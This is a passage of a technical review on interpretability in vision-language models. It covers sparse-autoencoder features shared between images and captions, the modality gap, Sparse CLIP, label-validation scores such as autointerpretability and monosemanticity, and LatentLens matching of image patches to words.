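Removing features is a better test than the bridge ratio because it measures whether images and captions can still be matched. Dhimoïla and colleagues set the strengths of all single-modality features to zero and rebuilt the vectors from the rest. Recall fell by an average of 5.2 percentage points on COCO and 2.6 points on the web images. Accuracy at naming ImageNet objects rose by 0.7 points. The two-modality features evidently retain most of the information needed for matching, although CLIP ViT-B/32 lost 10 points on COCO and 12 on the web images.

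These results are for reconstructed vectors. Reconstruction alone lowered COCO recall from 71% to 53% for CLIP ViT-B/32 and from 81% to 64% for SigLIP 2, a larger drop than the removal caused afterwards. The dictionary may therefore be missing some features that link details of pictures to details of captions.

The removal also nearly closed the modality gap. Subtracting each modality's average closes the distance between the averages and slightly raised recall, but the image and caption vectors are still distributed differently. After the subtraction, a test based on distances to neighbouring image vectors could still separate CLIP's captions from its images with 99% accuracy, compared with 63% after the removal (chance is 50%).

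Some of the removed features seem to represent hardly any content. The strongest text-only features pointed in nearly the same direction, with an average cosine similarity of 0.96, and never fired together. As a group they were active on nearly half of all inputs, and therefore on most captions. Dhimoïla and colleagues interpret them as small variations on a constant "this is text" direction. Weighting features by strength gives such directions a lot of influence, which may partly explain why single-modality features dominate so heavily in the results of Papadimitriou and colleagues, though they used a different autoencoder.

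Other single-modality features do represent content. Image-only features responded to logos, product covers and badly cropped pictures, while text-only features responded to news and lists of names. Captions seldom mention bad cropping, so it makes sense that a feature for it has no counterpart in text.

### One concept with two directions

Both kinds of shared dictionary give each entry a single direction. In *Same Concept, Different Directions*, Lee, Kwon and colleagues (2026) tested whether one direction is enough. They trained separate autoencoders on image vectors and text vectors, then looked for image and text features that fire on the same matching image-text pairs. In CLIP, MetaCLIP, OpenCLIP and SigLIP 2, even features with a correlation of 0.8 or more usually pointed in noticeably different directions, a mismatch they call cross-modal feature heterogeneity. For example, one pair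 of features for baseball had a cosine of 0.58.

Choosing pairs by correlation could favour concepts that merely occur together, so the researchers also used COCO's object labels. For each of 65 categories, they picked the image feature that best separated pictures with the object from pictures without it, and did the same for captions. The average cosine between the directions of the image and caption features was 0.489, or an angle of about 61 degrees.

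Part of this difference comes from the autoencoders. When Lee and colleagues trained two autoencoders on the same modality, matched features had an average cosine of 0.83, or about 34 degrees, even though the model's own features were the same in both runs. The average between images and text was 0.44, or about 64 degrees, but it rose to about 0.73, or 43 degrees, among the 5% of features most stable across runs. The difference between modalities is therefore probably real, but smaller than the overall average suggests.

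The two features may also cover slightly different concepts. The image feature that best detects ties might respond to suits, while the text feature responds to the word "tie". The angle between them would then partly reflect a difference in meaning.

### When "striped" gets one entry and when it gets two

Suppose "striped" has one direction in images and another in text, 40 degrees apart. On a plane they can be

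image: (0.940, 0.342)

text: (0.940, −0.342)

The cosine between them is 0.766. Assume that both occur equally often with strength 1, that nothing else is active, and that the autoencoder may use one entry per input.

With two entries, one for each direction, the reconstruction is perfect. With one entry, the best direction is halfway between them, (1, 0). A striped picture activates it with strength 0.940 and is reconstructed as (0.940, 0), with a squared error of 0.342² = 0.117. The text has the same error, for a total of 0.234. An ordinary autoencoder with spare entries will therefore learn two, even though both represent stripes.

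When the dictionary has too few entries, the autoencoder merges the directions that are closest together. Suppose the image and text directions for "striped" are 40 degrees apart, and the image direction for "gridded" is 30 degrees from the image direction for "striped", on the side away from the text direction. The dictionary has only two entries for these three directions. Merging two equally common directions at an angle θ adds 1 − cos θ to the reconstruction error, which is 0.234 for the two "striped" directions but only 0.134 for the two image directions. The autoencoder therefore learns one entry for striped or gridded pictures and another for sentences about stripes. Lee and colleagues prove a general version of this result for features that rarely occur together.

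An alignment term can change the outcome. In the simplified form that Lee and colleagues analyse, the loss falls by λ times the product of the two strengths whenever a picture and its caption use the same entry. Two separate entries get no reward. The merged entry gets 0.940 × 0.940 = 0.883, so its total loss is

0.234 − 0.883λ

This is below zero, the loss with two entries, when λ is greater than 0.265. For a cosine of ρ, the general threshold is

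λ* = 2(1 − ρ) / (1 + ρ)

At 61 degrees the threshold would be about 0.69, so concepts with very different directions need more pressure before they merge. These values don't translate directly into the β of Dhimoïla and colleagues, who compare normalised codes with many active features.

If an input can activate two entries, the dictionary can instead contain (1, 0) for stripes, (0, 1) for images and (0, −1) for text. A striped picture is then 0.940 times the stripes entry plus 0.342 times the image entry, and a sentence about stripes is 0.940 times the stripes entry plus 0.342 times the text entry. Both reconstructions are perfect, and both use the same stripes entry.

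The same vectors can therefore be described either as one concept with two directions or as one shared feature plus something specific to each modality. The shared description needs fewer dictionary entries if the image and text directions differ in the same way for many concepts. For 100 such concepts, it needs 102 entries, one per concept and one per modality, instead of 200. If the difference is unique to each concept, this advantage disappears. Comparing these differences across concepts would show which description fits better, but neither group reports doing so.

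Lee and colleagues prove that a modality gap implies that at least one concept has two directions, but the proof assumes that a picture and its caption contain exactly the same features at the same strengths. Image-only features, such as the one for bad cropping, break that assumption and can produce a gap even if every shared concept has one direction.

### Matching features after training

Lee and colleagues kept the separate autoencoders and paired their features afterwards, so that one entry would not have to represent two directions. They chose the one-to-one pairing with the highest total correlation across 2.8 million image-caption pairs. The pairing renumbers the text features without changing their directions.

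The researchers then matched COCO pictures with captions by comparing only the feature strengths. With the paired features, a picture's own caption ranked first 16.0% of the time, compared with 6.1% for an ordinary shared dictionary and 4.7% for one with the Iso-Energy term. Reconstruction was about equally good in all three. The advantage varied with the number of active features. With 64 active features instead of 32, a different alignment method did slightly better on this measure but worse at finding pictures from captions.

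These percentages are much lower than the recall in the table above because the tasks differ. Dhimoïla and colleagues turned the features back into vectors before comparing them, so two features with similar directions contribute to the match even if they are separate dictionary entries. Comparing feature strengths directly does not count such pairs. The ordinary shared dictionary's low score fits the finding that related image and text features often occupy different entries.

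Even for objects, the pairing is far from complete, joining the independently chosen image and text features for 29 of the 65 COCO categories. The ordinary shared dictionary joined them for 16, or 18 with the Iso-Energy term added. In a single-run comparison, allowing mixtures of features instead of strict pairs raised the share of captions found from 18.7% to 25.5%. This result and the clusters of bridges suggest that a concept may often correspond to a few image features and a few text features.

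### Building shared features into CLIP's training

All these autoencoders analyse a finished model. In *Sparse CLIP*, Qin, Venhoff and colleagues (2026) instead trained CLIP so that its own output is a sparse list of features. They made the final layer of each encoder much wider and added a ReLU, which sets negative outputs to zero. They trained their main models, which have 55,296 outputs, 72 times the usual number, on 2.2 billion image-text pairs. In the sparser one, roughly 260 outputs (about 0.47%) are active at a time.

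This design favours sharing. Because it has no negative numbers, every term in the dot product of a picture and a caption is zero or positive, and a term is positive only if both inputs activate the same output. An image-only output for stripes and a text-only output for stripes therefore contribute nothing to the match. The bridges that Papadimitriou and colleagues describe cannot form here, because two different outputs are always at right angles.

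As expected, most features in the sparser model fire on both images and text, and this was already true after 1% of training. So a CLIP-type model can work with a largely shared dictionary, but this doesn't show that ordinary CLIP has one. Qin and colleagues note that their findings do not transfer directly to existing models.

The two sparse models classified images about as accurately as a standard model trained for comparison. On six general image classification tests, the less sparse model averaged 75.6%, while the sparser model and the standard model both averaged 75.1%. The wider layer adds 14% more parameters to the image encoder, so these results may not be due to sparsity alone. Both sparse models did worse than the standard model at matching COCO pictures with captions. For example, the sparser model put the right caption first for 57.0% of pictures, compared with 62.7% for the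 standard model. Qin and colleagues suspect that sparse models concentrate on the main subject, whereas COCO captions often describe several things. If so, the models might lose details such as a striped cloth in the background.

Features are easy to name because the text and image encoders share an output space. Qin and colleagues ran 98,619 words through the text encoder and listed the words that activated each feature most. They did the same with 80,000 pictures. Features whose top words were "dog" and "cat" had matching pictures, including photographs, logos and images of the written words. The team reports a close match for most features, but judged this by looking at the words and pictures and did not score the matches as benchmarks of label quality do.

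A feature can fire on both images and captions even when its pictures and words don't match. One feature first responded to eye make-up. By the end of training, its top word was "conjunctivitis", but some of its top pictures still showed eye make-up. The word would be wrong for those pictures even if the feature's modality score were perfectly balanced. Another feature changed from beards to the actor Ryan Gosling and then to the footballer David Beckham.

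An intervention gives stronger evidence of shared features for objects. Qin and colleagues connected the sparser encoder to a language model, Llama 3.1 8B, and asked for the main subject of each of 50,000 ImageNet pictures. They used the text encoder to find the features for the correct label and for a random other label. In the picture's representation, they then set the correct label's features to zero and raised the other label's features. The answers shifted from the correct label towards the other one. Changing one or two features worked reasonably well, but making large changes to many features often produced abnormally long, corrupted answers. Features chosen with a word can therefore change what a model reports about a picture, which is close to what it means for images and captions to share a dictionary.

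### Features for texture, shape and outline

The published examples include only a few features related to visual form. The most relevant is a SigLIP feature that Papadimitriou and colleagues label "many things", which fires on pictures of many disorganised objects. The text features with the highest bridge scores to it respond to captions about a large group of vases standing together, a line of briefcases and a line of elephants. The researchers take this as a hint that SigLIP represents the idea of "several" across images and text.

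The pictures and captions match in number but not in arrangement, since a line of elephants is at least roughly regular and a disorganised pile is not. The example therefore supports a link for quantity, and perhaps for repeated objects, but not for regular spacing. It is even weaker evidence for a link involving the bands on a single vase, which are parts of a surface rather than separate objects.

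A CLIP feature in the same study activates on old outdoor photographs with rounded edges. The rounded edges are those of the photographic print, and the pictures also share faded colours, so the feature isn't a detector of curved outlines. A SigLIP 2 feature for pasta with broccoli responds to pictures with similar colours, textures and shapes. A feature that represented only the dish would also respond to these pictures, so they don't show whether the feature tracks visual appearance.

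Dhimoïla and colleagues describe their two-modality features as colours, objects and actions. They also used the dictionary to edit a picture's vector with a sentence, for example to turn a red shoe into a blue one. On a collection of clothing photographs, using only the sentence's two-modality features improved retrieval of the intended item by 0.2 to 1.8 percentage points. Such sentences may well mention stripes and prints, but the results do not separate these from colour. Lee and colleagues tested object categories, and the features Qin and colleagues discuss are mostly animals, plants, people and places. No study reports a feature for symmetry, figure and ground, or self-similarity.

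We therefore don't know whether images and text share features for form more or less than features for objects. Some standard scores could also underrate form features. Qin and colleagues measure clarity, the average similarity between the CLIP vectors of pictures that activate a feature. A good feature for stripes should fire on zebras, shirts and vases, which CLIP places far apart, so it would score lower than a feature for zebras.

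There is some reason to expect less sharing for form. Lee and colleagues show that, when few features are active at once, a concept's contribution to the average similarity of matching pairs is roughly proportional to

(φ · ψ) × E(z²)

where φ and ψ are its image and text directions and z is its strength. Training therefore has more to gain from aligning concepts that occur often and strongly. If captions mention "dog" more often than "striped", and "striped" more often than "symmetrical", the angles between image and text directions should increase in that order. The exception would be a form word that nearly always accompanies one object, since it could benefit from the object's alignment without having a feature of its own.

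Researchers could check this by applying the method that Lee and colleagues used for the 65 objects to the pictures in the Describable Textures Dataset and the written descriptions of them. For each texture word with enough descriptions, they could choose the best image feature and the best text feature independently, then measure the angle between them. To be fair, they would need to compare texture words with objects that are equally common in captions. Otherwise, a larger angle for "woven" than for "dog" might reflect only how rarely people write "woven".

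## How well labels on visual features hold up when tested

Finding an image feature for "woven" is only useful if the word fits the feature. Researchers have often judged the fit by looking at the few pictures that activate the feature most. In *Verifying the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Chiaburu, Motzkus and colleagues (2026) used a stricter test, checking whether a language model could use a label to predict where a feature fires in new pictures. The predictions were moderately good at best, and other common measures of interpretability gave different rankings.

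### Predicting a feature's activity from its label

Chiaburu and colleagues trained sparse autoencoders on patch vectors from the final layers of DINOv2, SigLIP and an ordinary vision transformer (ViT). They used three picture collections: birds, 100 ImageNet classes and the Caltech 101 objects. Each dictionary had 12,288 entries, and they scored the 200 with the highest average activation, after excluding those that rarely fired. The method, which comes from research on language models, has four steps:

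1. LLaVA describes the texture, shapes and colours in each cell of a 4 × 4 grid laid over a picture.
2. A language model, Gemma, receives the captions and activation strengths for five of the feature's top ten pictures and writes a one-sentence label.
3. Gemma receives this label and the captions for the other five top pictures and five random ones, and predicts the feature's strength in all 160 cells.
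4. The autointerpretability score is the correlation between the predicted and true strengths.

The table gives the range of average scores across the three collections. TopK autoencoders keep only the strongest entries.

| Autoencoder | Active entries per patch | DINOv2 | ViT | SigLIP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | about 6,100 | 0.20–0.35 | 0.15–0.21 | 0.25–0.35 |
| TopK | about 2,400 | 0.06–0.16 | 0.02–0.05 | 0.06–0.15 |
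| Matching pursuit | 100 | 0.35–0.43 | 0.28–0.42 | 0.28–0.32 |

The first two autoencoders are hardly sparse. They use thousands of entries to describe a vector of 384 numbers (DINOv2) or 768 (the others), so training puts little pressure on any entry to represent a single property. The matching pursuit results are therefore the fairest test of sparse features. SigLIP, the only one of the three models trained with captions, has the lowest matching pursuit scores.

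Two baselines suggest that the scores measure something real. When the researchers shuffled the captions, the average score in one setup fell from 0.35 to −0.01. They also used the bird pictures to score DINOv2's own units, without a dictionary. In the final layer, the units averaged 0.28, compared with 0.35 for the entries in the ordinary autoencoder's dictionary. At layers 2, 5 and 8, the units scored 0.30, 0.28 and 0.24, while the dictionary scored 0.30, 0.40 and 0.30. But most of the 200 units at these earlier layers had no score because the true and predicted strengths were all zero. At layer 2, only 19 units had a score.

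A survey compared Gemma with 16 people, who labelled two DINOv2 features, one for branches and one for water, and predicted how strong each would be in new pictures. Across 14 pictures, the participants' scores had a correlation of 0.62 with Gemma's, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.13 to 0.87. Neither feature was mainly about visual form.

A label can also score well without being quite right. Gemma's label for one feature, green vegetation, scored 0.76. But in the pictures used to write the label, a patch of cloudy sky activated the feature as strongly as a leaf did. In the test pictures, the feature had a strength of 4 on a patch with a bird's head and 5 on a patch of grass, but 1 or 2 on some patches that probably came from a random picture. Much of the correlation may come from telling top pictures from random ones. For example, if four patches have true strengths of 5, 4,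 1 and 1, a prediction that only separates the first two from the last two has a correlation of 0.98 with the true strengths.

The grid also limits which labels about form the method can test. A caption for one cell can mention stripes or a curved edge, but not that the two sides of a vase mirror each other, so a symmetry feature could get a low score even if it detected symmetry perfectly.

### Scoring how similar a feature's pictures are

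Pach, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Learn Monosemantic Features in Vision-Language Models*, proposed a measure that needs no label. Their monosemanticity score is high when the pictures that activate a feature resemble one another. DINOv2 supplies the cosine similarity sₙₘ between pictures n and m, and each pair counts in proportion to how strongly both pictures activate the feature:

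MS = Σ aₙaₘsₙₘ / Σ aₙaₘ

Here the strengths a run from 0 to 1, and the sums cover all pairs of different pictures. Suppose a feature fires with strength 1 on two zebras, 0.5 on a striped shirt and 0 on a plain vase. The zebras have a similarity of 0.9 to each other and 0.2 to the shirt. The score is

(1 × 0.9 + 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.5 × 0.2) / (1 + 0.5 + 0.5) = 0.55

If the feature ignored the shirt, its score would rise to 0.9. The measure therefore gives a higher score to a zebra feature than to a stripes feature, as the clarity score for Sparse CLIP does. Using DINOv2 for scoring may make this worse, because its image vectors matched textures poorly in tests by Eppel and colleagues.

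In CLIP, the best units scored only 0.01, while the best autoencoder features scored between 0.57 and 1.00, depending on the layer and dictionary size. These are maximum scores, and a larger dictionary has more chances to contain a high one. A feature that fires only on a few near-identical photographs could also score close to 1. A dictionary with as many features as the layer has units provides better evidence, and about 90% of its features scored higher than the units.

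Pach and colleagues tested the score in a survey with 1,000 questions and 71 participants. For each question, participants saw the top 16 pictures for each of two features and chose the set that looked "more similar and focused on the same thing". The majority choice matched the score's ranking 79.0% of the time. The match was 55.7% when the two features' scores differed by less than 0.1, and 93.5% when they differed by 0.8 to 0.9. The score thus largely matches people's judgments of which pictures belong together, but participants weren't asked to name what the pictures shared.

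Some evidence about labels comes from an experiment in which researchers strengthened single features in CLIP's image encoder and had LLaVA write titles for scientific articles. They had labeled one feature "polka dots" based on the pictures that activated it most strongly, and they report that the titles took up elements of those pictures. In a larger test of 1,000 features, LLaVA was given a blank white image and had to answer with one word. Strengthening a feature raised the average CLIP similarity between this word and the feature's top pictures from 0.212 to 0.259. For comparison, random pairs of pictures and class names scored 0.185, and correct pairs scored 0.283. The features therefore influence word choice, but a higher score doesn't confirm a label, because a word such as "dress" could also match pictures of polka-dot dresses.

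Chiaburu and colleagues found no correlation between monosemanticity and their autointerpretability score, but their way of calculating monosemanticity may partly explain this. They divided by the number of picture pairs, as in the formula Pach and colleagues printed, instead of by the sum of the weights. That formula could hardly produce the published scores near 1. It gives a low score to a feature that rarely activates, however similar the pictures that activate it are. In the zebra example, dividing by all six pairs gives 0.18, and adding 96 pictures that don't activate the feature lowers the score to 0.0002. In all nine combinations of model and picture collection, the ordinary autoencoder scored highest on monosemanticity and matching pursuit lowest, the same order as their numbers of active entries.

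### Features for one patch and for the whole picture

A feature that fires on one patch may be responding to that patch alone or to the whole picture. Ro, Choi and Kim (2026), in *Beyond Semantics*, call the extent of the picture a feature responds to its information scope. To estimate it for CLIP, they took two crops of the same picture, shifted by one patch in each direction. Most patches appear in both crops with identical pixels, but their positions and some of their surroundings differ. A feature that depends only on local content should fire on the same part of the picture in both crops.

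The Contextual Dependency Score measures how far the activation moves:

CDS = (1/KD) Σ EMD(M₁, M₂)

M₁ and M₂ are the feature's activation maps in the shared area, scaled to sum to one. EMD, the earth mover's distance, is the smallest average distance that activation must travel to turn one map into the other. D is the diagonal of the shared area, and the sum covers the K = 5 pictures that activate the feature most. In CLIP ViT-B/16, the shared area is 13 × 13 patches, with a diagonal of about 18.4. If all the activation moves three patches across and four down, the distance is 5 and the picture's score is 5/18.4, or 0.27. If the activation stays on the same content, the score is 0.

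Most features had low scores, but the distribution also had separate peaks at higher scores. Ro and colleagues placed a threshold between the low and high scores, at 0.14 for ViT-B/16, which put 29% of that model's features in the high-scoring group. In two larger models, the shares were 15% and 32%. The high-scoring features fired mainly on outlier tokens, which are patches with unusually large vectors. Earlier research has linked these tokens to information about the whole image.

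Removing the low-scoring features from ViT-B/16 reduced a segmentation probe's score from 25.9 to 11.7, while removing the high-scoring ones left it at 26.0. This fits the idea that low-scoring features carry local detail. However, the low-scoring group was more than twice as large, and the comparison did not include removing random groups of the same sizes.

Ro and colleagues did not test boundary or symmetry features. A boundary feature should have a low score, because an outline stays on the same patches when the crop shifts. A symmetry feature needs evidence from both sides of an object, but its score could be high or low. If it fires along the mirror axis, its activation will stay there in both crops and the score will be low. The score measures how stable a feature's position is, which is not quite the same as how much of the picture it depends on. Hiding half of a vase would test that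 dependence more directly, as masking the rabbit did for DINOv2's "Elsewhere" entries.

### Human annotations and random baselines

Klotz, Dantas and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating the Interpretability of Sparse Autoencoders with Concept Annotations*, compared features from CLIP and DINOv2 with labels people had given to images. The labels covered 312 attributes of birds, such as a striped breast or a cone-shaped bill, and 80 kinds of object in COCO. For each label, they chose up to three features whose activity best predicted it, and counted the label as present if any of them fired.

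This rule works if an autoencoder has split "striped breast" into features for different striped birds. It works less well if the model combines a stripes feature with a breast feature, because the rule would also accept a bird with striped wings.

The researchers then tested the matches on edited photographs. An image generator changed one attribute, for example from a solid to a spotted breast, and kept the bird, its pose and the background. After checks, 2,933 pairs remained. The score is

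TAPAScore = Δ_add − Δ_rem

where each Δ is the average change in whether the matched features fire, for the attribute added and the one removed. If the "spotted" features switch on in 60% of pairs and the "solid" features switch off in 50%, the score is 0.6 − (−0.5) = 1.1. The maximum is 2.

This score dropped to near zero for both an untrained autoencoder and random activations, and the match with annotations also fell clearly. The average monosemanticity score, however, barely distinguished trained autoencoders from either baseline. This conflicts with the survey by Pach and colleagues, in which the monosemanticity score agreed well with people's judgments. But they designed it for individual features, and an average can hide a minority of good ones.

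Features that matched the annotations did not always pass the editing test. With one common type of autoencoder, larger dictionaries matched the bird annotations better, up to 2,048 entries, but responded less reliably to edits. On the bird pairs, features matched to an attribute that the edit should not have changed still switched on or off about 21% of the time. Some of these changes may be correct responses to flawed edits, since a recheck rejected 10.7% of a sample of pairs that had passed the automatic check.

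*Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) reports a less favourable comparison with random baselines, on language models. Autoencoders with some parts frozen at random values performed nearly as well as fully trained ones, with a gap of only 3 to 8% when probes could use five features at once. This is compatible with the result from Klotz and colleagues, because their baseline autoencoder had no training, while a partly frozen one can still adapt its other parts. Running the editing test on partly frozen autoencoders would show whether learned directions matter for visual labels.

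### Asking people to locate and name features

In *Capability ≠ Interpretability*, Colin, Goetschalckx and colleagues (2026) analysed about 13,400 responses from 377 people on features from six vision transformers. Participants viewed pictures that activate a feature, then either clicked where they thought it would fire in a new picture or described it in their own words.

Earlier studies showed people pictures that strongly activate a neuron, then asked which of two new pictures also activates it. Colin and colleagues repeated this kind of test but replaced the strongly activating pictures with uninformative ones. People chose correctly 60.0% of the time for one model and 53.6% for another, where guessing would give 50%. Adjusting for these baselines reversed the published ranking of the two models.

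On the clicking task, where chance is 50 out of 100, a ViT trained to classify images scored 86, CLIP 79.7, SigLIP 71.4 and DINOv2 71. Participants were most confident about DINOv2's features, although their descriptions of these features agreed least with one another. Confidence in a label is therefore poor evidence that the label is right, and this includes names such as "border" that researchers chose after inspecting DINOv2's heatmaps.

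Models whose features fired in small areas did better on both tasks. The correlation with the clicking score was 0.91, but it was calculated from only six models. If the pattern also holds for individual features, people should find it easier to name a feature for a short edge than one for the symmetry of a whole object.

### Three ways to mislabel a feature for form

The pictures that activate a feature most strongly may share an object as well as a pattern. Klotz and colleagues matched one feature to "sports ball", but its four top pictures all showed tennis scenes, and one had no visible ball. Similarly, a feature labelled "striped" may respond to zebras. Researchers can test this by changing the pattern while keeping the object, as with the edited birds, and then changing the object while keeping the pattern. A stripes feature should fire on a striped vase and a striped shirt but not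 on a zebra without stripes. If it also doesn't fire when dots of equal contrast replace the stripes, that would rule out a general response to dark and light areas.

A label can also be wrong because the word list lacks the right term. Matching to annotations can't find a concept that nobody annotated, just as TEXTSPAN can't return a text outside its pool. To check whether the score would reveal a missing term, researchers can delete a label that has already passed other checks, such as "striped", and run the matching again. If "gridded" then scores almost as well, a high score isn't enough to distinguish a correct label from its nearest substitute. Researchers could also add descriptions that people write in their own words to the list and see whether any predicts the feature's activity in new pictures better than the original label.

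A feature may also fire on many pictures that nobody has labelled. Suppose it fires on 1,000 pictures, and the top 20 are all striped but only 30% of the other 980 are. The label "striped" then fits only 314 of the 1,000. Researchers can detect this by sampling pictures at every level of activation and having people judge them without knowing how strongly the feature fired, as Cammarata did for curve detectors.

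Missing or incorrect annotations can make a good label look wrong. Klotz and colleagues found a visibly striped bird with the wrong annotation among the top pictures for "striped breast". Disagreements are therefore worth rechecking before counting them as errors. For "orange upperparts", such a check showed that three of the four top pictures had orange on the underparts, so the label had the right colour but the wrong body part.

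## Words that match image patches and drawn shapes inside language models

Chiaburu and colleagues tested labels for dictionary entries, but in a VLM built around a language model, researchers can instead look for words whose vectors lie close to that of a single image patch. In *LATENTLENS*, Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026) did this for 15 models and found a related word for 68% of sampled patches. Few of the words named a shape or a texture, which may reflect the method as much as the models. Separately, Anthropic found features in its Claude models that respond both to sentences about eyes and to eyes drawn in code or keyboard characters.

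### Looking up a patch in a vocabulary

In models like LLaVA, each visual token enters the language model as a vector h, which every layer then changes. Methods for finding words near h share three steps:

1. Score h against a reference vector for every candidate word.
2. Rank the candidates by score.
3. Return the words with the highest scores, usually five.

EmbeddingLens takes its reference vectors from the input vocabulary, the table that turns each word or word fragment into a vector before the first layer, and scores them by cosine similarity. LogitLens takes them from the output vocabulary, which the model uses to choose its next word, and scores them by dot product. Both methods use one fixed vector per vocabulary item, regardless of the sentence or layer. LogitLens also tends to return likely next words instead of what a patch contains. For a patch showing the word "couch" in a picture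 of printed text, it returned "es" and "potato", apparently because these can follow "couch".

LatentLens compares image patches with words in context. Krojer and colleagues ran 2.99 million captions from Visual Genome, a collection of pictures with short descriptions of their regions, through each language model. They stored the words' vectors at eight layers, keeping at most 20 per vocabulary item at each layer. LatentLens then uses cosine similarity to compare a visual token with the stored vectors from all eight layers.

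Suppose a patch of the banded vase has the vector (3, 4), and "bands" has the input vector (1, 0). The cosine between them is 0.6. In a middle layer, the vector for "bands" might be (0.6, 0.8) after "a vase with dark" and (0.8, −0.6) after "two rock". Its cosines with the patch are then 1 and 0, so the patch matches "bands" in the first phrase but not in the second.

Language models process text from left to right, so the vector stored for a word reflects only that word and the words before it. In "stone tower with gold clocks", the vector for "clocks" can contain information about the tower, but the vector for "stone" can't contain information about the clocks.

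### How many patches have a related word

Krojer and colleagues built nine of the 15 models by pairing each of three language models (OLMo, Qwen2 and Llama 3) with each of three image encoders (CLIP, SigLIP and DINOv2). They froze both parts and trained only a small connector between them on detailed captions. The other six were existing VLMs from the Molmo, LLaVA and Qwen families.

GPT-5 judged 100 patches for each model and layer. It received the picture, with a box around the patch and its eight neighbours, and the five words a method had returned for the patch. A patch counted as interpretable if at least one word named something visible in the box, described a related idea or named something elsewhere in the picture. On average across models and layers, 68% of patches counted as interpretable with LatentLens, 32% with EmbeddingLens and 24% with LogitLens.

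The researchers labelled 1,020 cases themselves and agreed with GPT-5 on 84.4%. Cohen's kappa corrects such a figure for chance:

κ = (p − c) / (1 − c)

where p is the observed agreement and c the agreement expected by chance. The reported kappa of 0.68 implies that chance alone would have given about 51%. GPT-5 therefore closed about two thirds of the gap between chance and perfect agreement.

The test is lenient, however. Krojer and colleagues trained a connector to answer only whether an object was at the top or the bottom of a picture. About 38% of patches still passed, compared with 72% after caption training, but they matched only a few generic words, such as "upper", "background" and "outside". Only 12% passed after the first 100 steps of caption training. The score of 68% is well above both 38% and 12%, but some of the patches counted in it probably matched equally vague words.

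LatentLens had the highest average score in all six existing VLMs, but its scores ranged from 86% for the smaller Molmo model to 33–35% for the largest LLaVA and Qwen models. In November 2026, Krojer and colleagues traced the low scores to "hubs", a few stored vectors that were the nearest neighbours of most patches whatever the picture showed. They removed the hubs by standardising every dimension, separately for patches and text. Afterwards, about 50 to 80% of patches passed at every layer in the three models with the largest drops.

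Fan, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Visual Tokens Really Encode*, report a much lower figure from a stricter test. They compared patches with the input vocabulary, as EmbeddingLens does, and checked whether the top five words included the object's exact label. About 2% of the patches on labelled objects passed at the input, and about 10% passed after the seventh layer. A patch of a church tower that matches "clocks" would pass the GPT-5 test but fail this one if the label were "church". Fan and colleagues also found that about 40% of visual tokens were nearly identical across pictures, and that removing them did not lower LLaVA's performance.

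### Why early patches resemble middle-layer text

In most of the models, patches that had just entered the language model were closest to words from several layers further on, rather than to words that had also just entered. With OLMo and SigLIP, most of the nearest neighbours of patches at the input came from layer 8. With Qwen2 and SigLIP, the nearest neighbours came from layer 16 at every stage. Krojer and colleagues call this pattern the Mid-Layer Leap, and all six existing VLMs showed it too.

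Their explanation is that an image encoder has already combined information from across the picture before the language model receives it, so a patch of the vase arrives with information about its surroundings. A word arrives without context, and the first few layers have to add it. For example, the vector for "bands" becomes specific to vases only after those layers have incorporated the preceding words.

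The patch vectors then change little. In the models with frozen parts, the cosine similarity between a patch's vector and its own input vector often stayed above 0.8 until the middle layers, while a word's often fell below 0.4 by layer 4. One reason is that patch vectors are longer. Krojer and colleagues found that they were often 10 to 100 times as long as text vectors. A layer rescales its input before computing an update, so longer vectors don't receive larger updates. An update of length 1, at right angles to the vector it is added to, turns a vector of length 1 by 45 degrees but a vector of length 50 by only about 1 degree.

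Fan and colleagues tested whether visual tokens need the early layers by training versions of LLaVA-1.5 in which these tokens enter at a later layer. The average score over several groups of benchmarks was 52.7 for the normal model, 53.3 with entry at layer 5 and 51.3 with entry at layer 10. These small differences suggest that the first few layers contribute little to processing patches. They also shrank the visual vectors to a hundredth of their length. The early layers then changed these vectors about as much as they change word vectors, and the model's performance fell. That result is harder to interpret because the model had never trained with such short vectors.

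The layer numbers are approximate. The stored vectors come from layers 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 24 and two near the end, so a best match at layer 8 could mean any layer between 4 and 16. A hub, meaning a vector that is close to many others, could also make every patch seem to match layer 16 if it were stored from that layer. But Palacios and colleagues used a different measure and also found the closest agreement between pictures and captions in the middle layers.

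### Reading words from DINOv2

DINOv2 was trained without captions, but its patches were about as easy to match with words as those of CLIP and SigLIP. With Llama 3, 77% of DINOv2 patches could be matched with words, compared with 62% of SigLIP patches.

The words came from the connector, which did train on captions. But the connector handles each patch separately, so it can't use information from the rest of the picture. Any information about a clock that a patch carries into the language model must already have been in DINOv2's vector for that patch. DINOv2's features therefore separate patches in ways that a small network can translate into differences between words. For CLIP paired with OLMo, a single matrix worked as well as the three-layer connector, but Krojer and colleagues did not report this test for DINOv2.

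A model's image patches can match words even when its captions are poor. The models with DINOv2 scored 4.3 to 4.5 out of 10 for caption quality, while those with CLIP and SigLIP scored 6.6 to 7.1. The results don't show whether the border entries that Fel and colleagues found in DINOv2 match words such as "rim" or "edge".

The experiment with top and bottom shows how much the training task matters, because none of the five nearest words after that training were the same as after caption training. Captions that seldom mention symmetry would do little to train a connector to represent it, as with CLIP.

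### Colours, textures, shapes and parts

Between 45 and 50% of the matched words were nouns, and about 5% were adjectives. Colour words made up 5 to 6% of the matches in early layers and about 3% in late ones. Shape words and texture words each stayed below 1% throughout.

GPT-5 also sorted the related words into three categories. Over the nine trained models and Qwen2-VL, 65% were concrete, meaning that they named something visible in the box. Another 19% were abstract and 16% were global, meaning that they named something elsewhere in the picture. The six most frequent words in each category show what these percentages contain:

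| Category | Most frequent words |
|---|---|
| Concrete | black, white, gray, brown, windows, orange |
| Abstract | foreground, background, backdrop, lush, profile, expression |
| Global | google, arrows, helicopters, trees, circle, button |

"Windows" is one of many words for parts of objects, but Krojer and colleagues did not count parts separately from whole objects. "Circle" is the only word for a shape among the 18, and it appears in the global category, so it described something outside the box.

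In captions such as "dogs in the foreground", "foreground" refers to the near part of a scene, not to one side of a contour, so "foreground" and "background" are less relevant to figure-ground organisation than they look. "Background" was also one of the generic words that remained after the training on top and bottom.

Patches may still contain information about shape and texture despite the low counts for those words. The count considers only the matched word, so a patch that matches "shirt" in "a striped shirt" counts as a noun match even if "striped" made the vectors similar. Krojer and colleagues also note that Visual Genome's captions emphasise objects. A fairer measure would divide the share of shape words among the matches by their share among the stored vectors. If "oval", "round" and similar words made up 0.3% of the stored vectors and 0.6% of the matches, patches would match them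 twice as often as expected.

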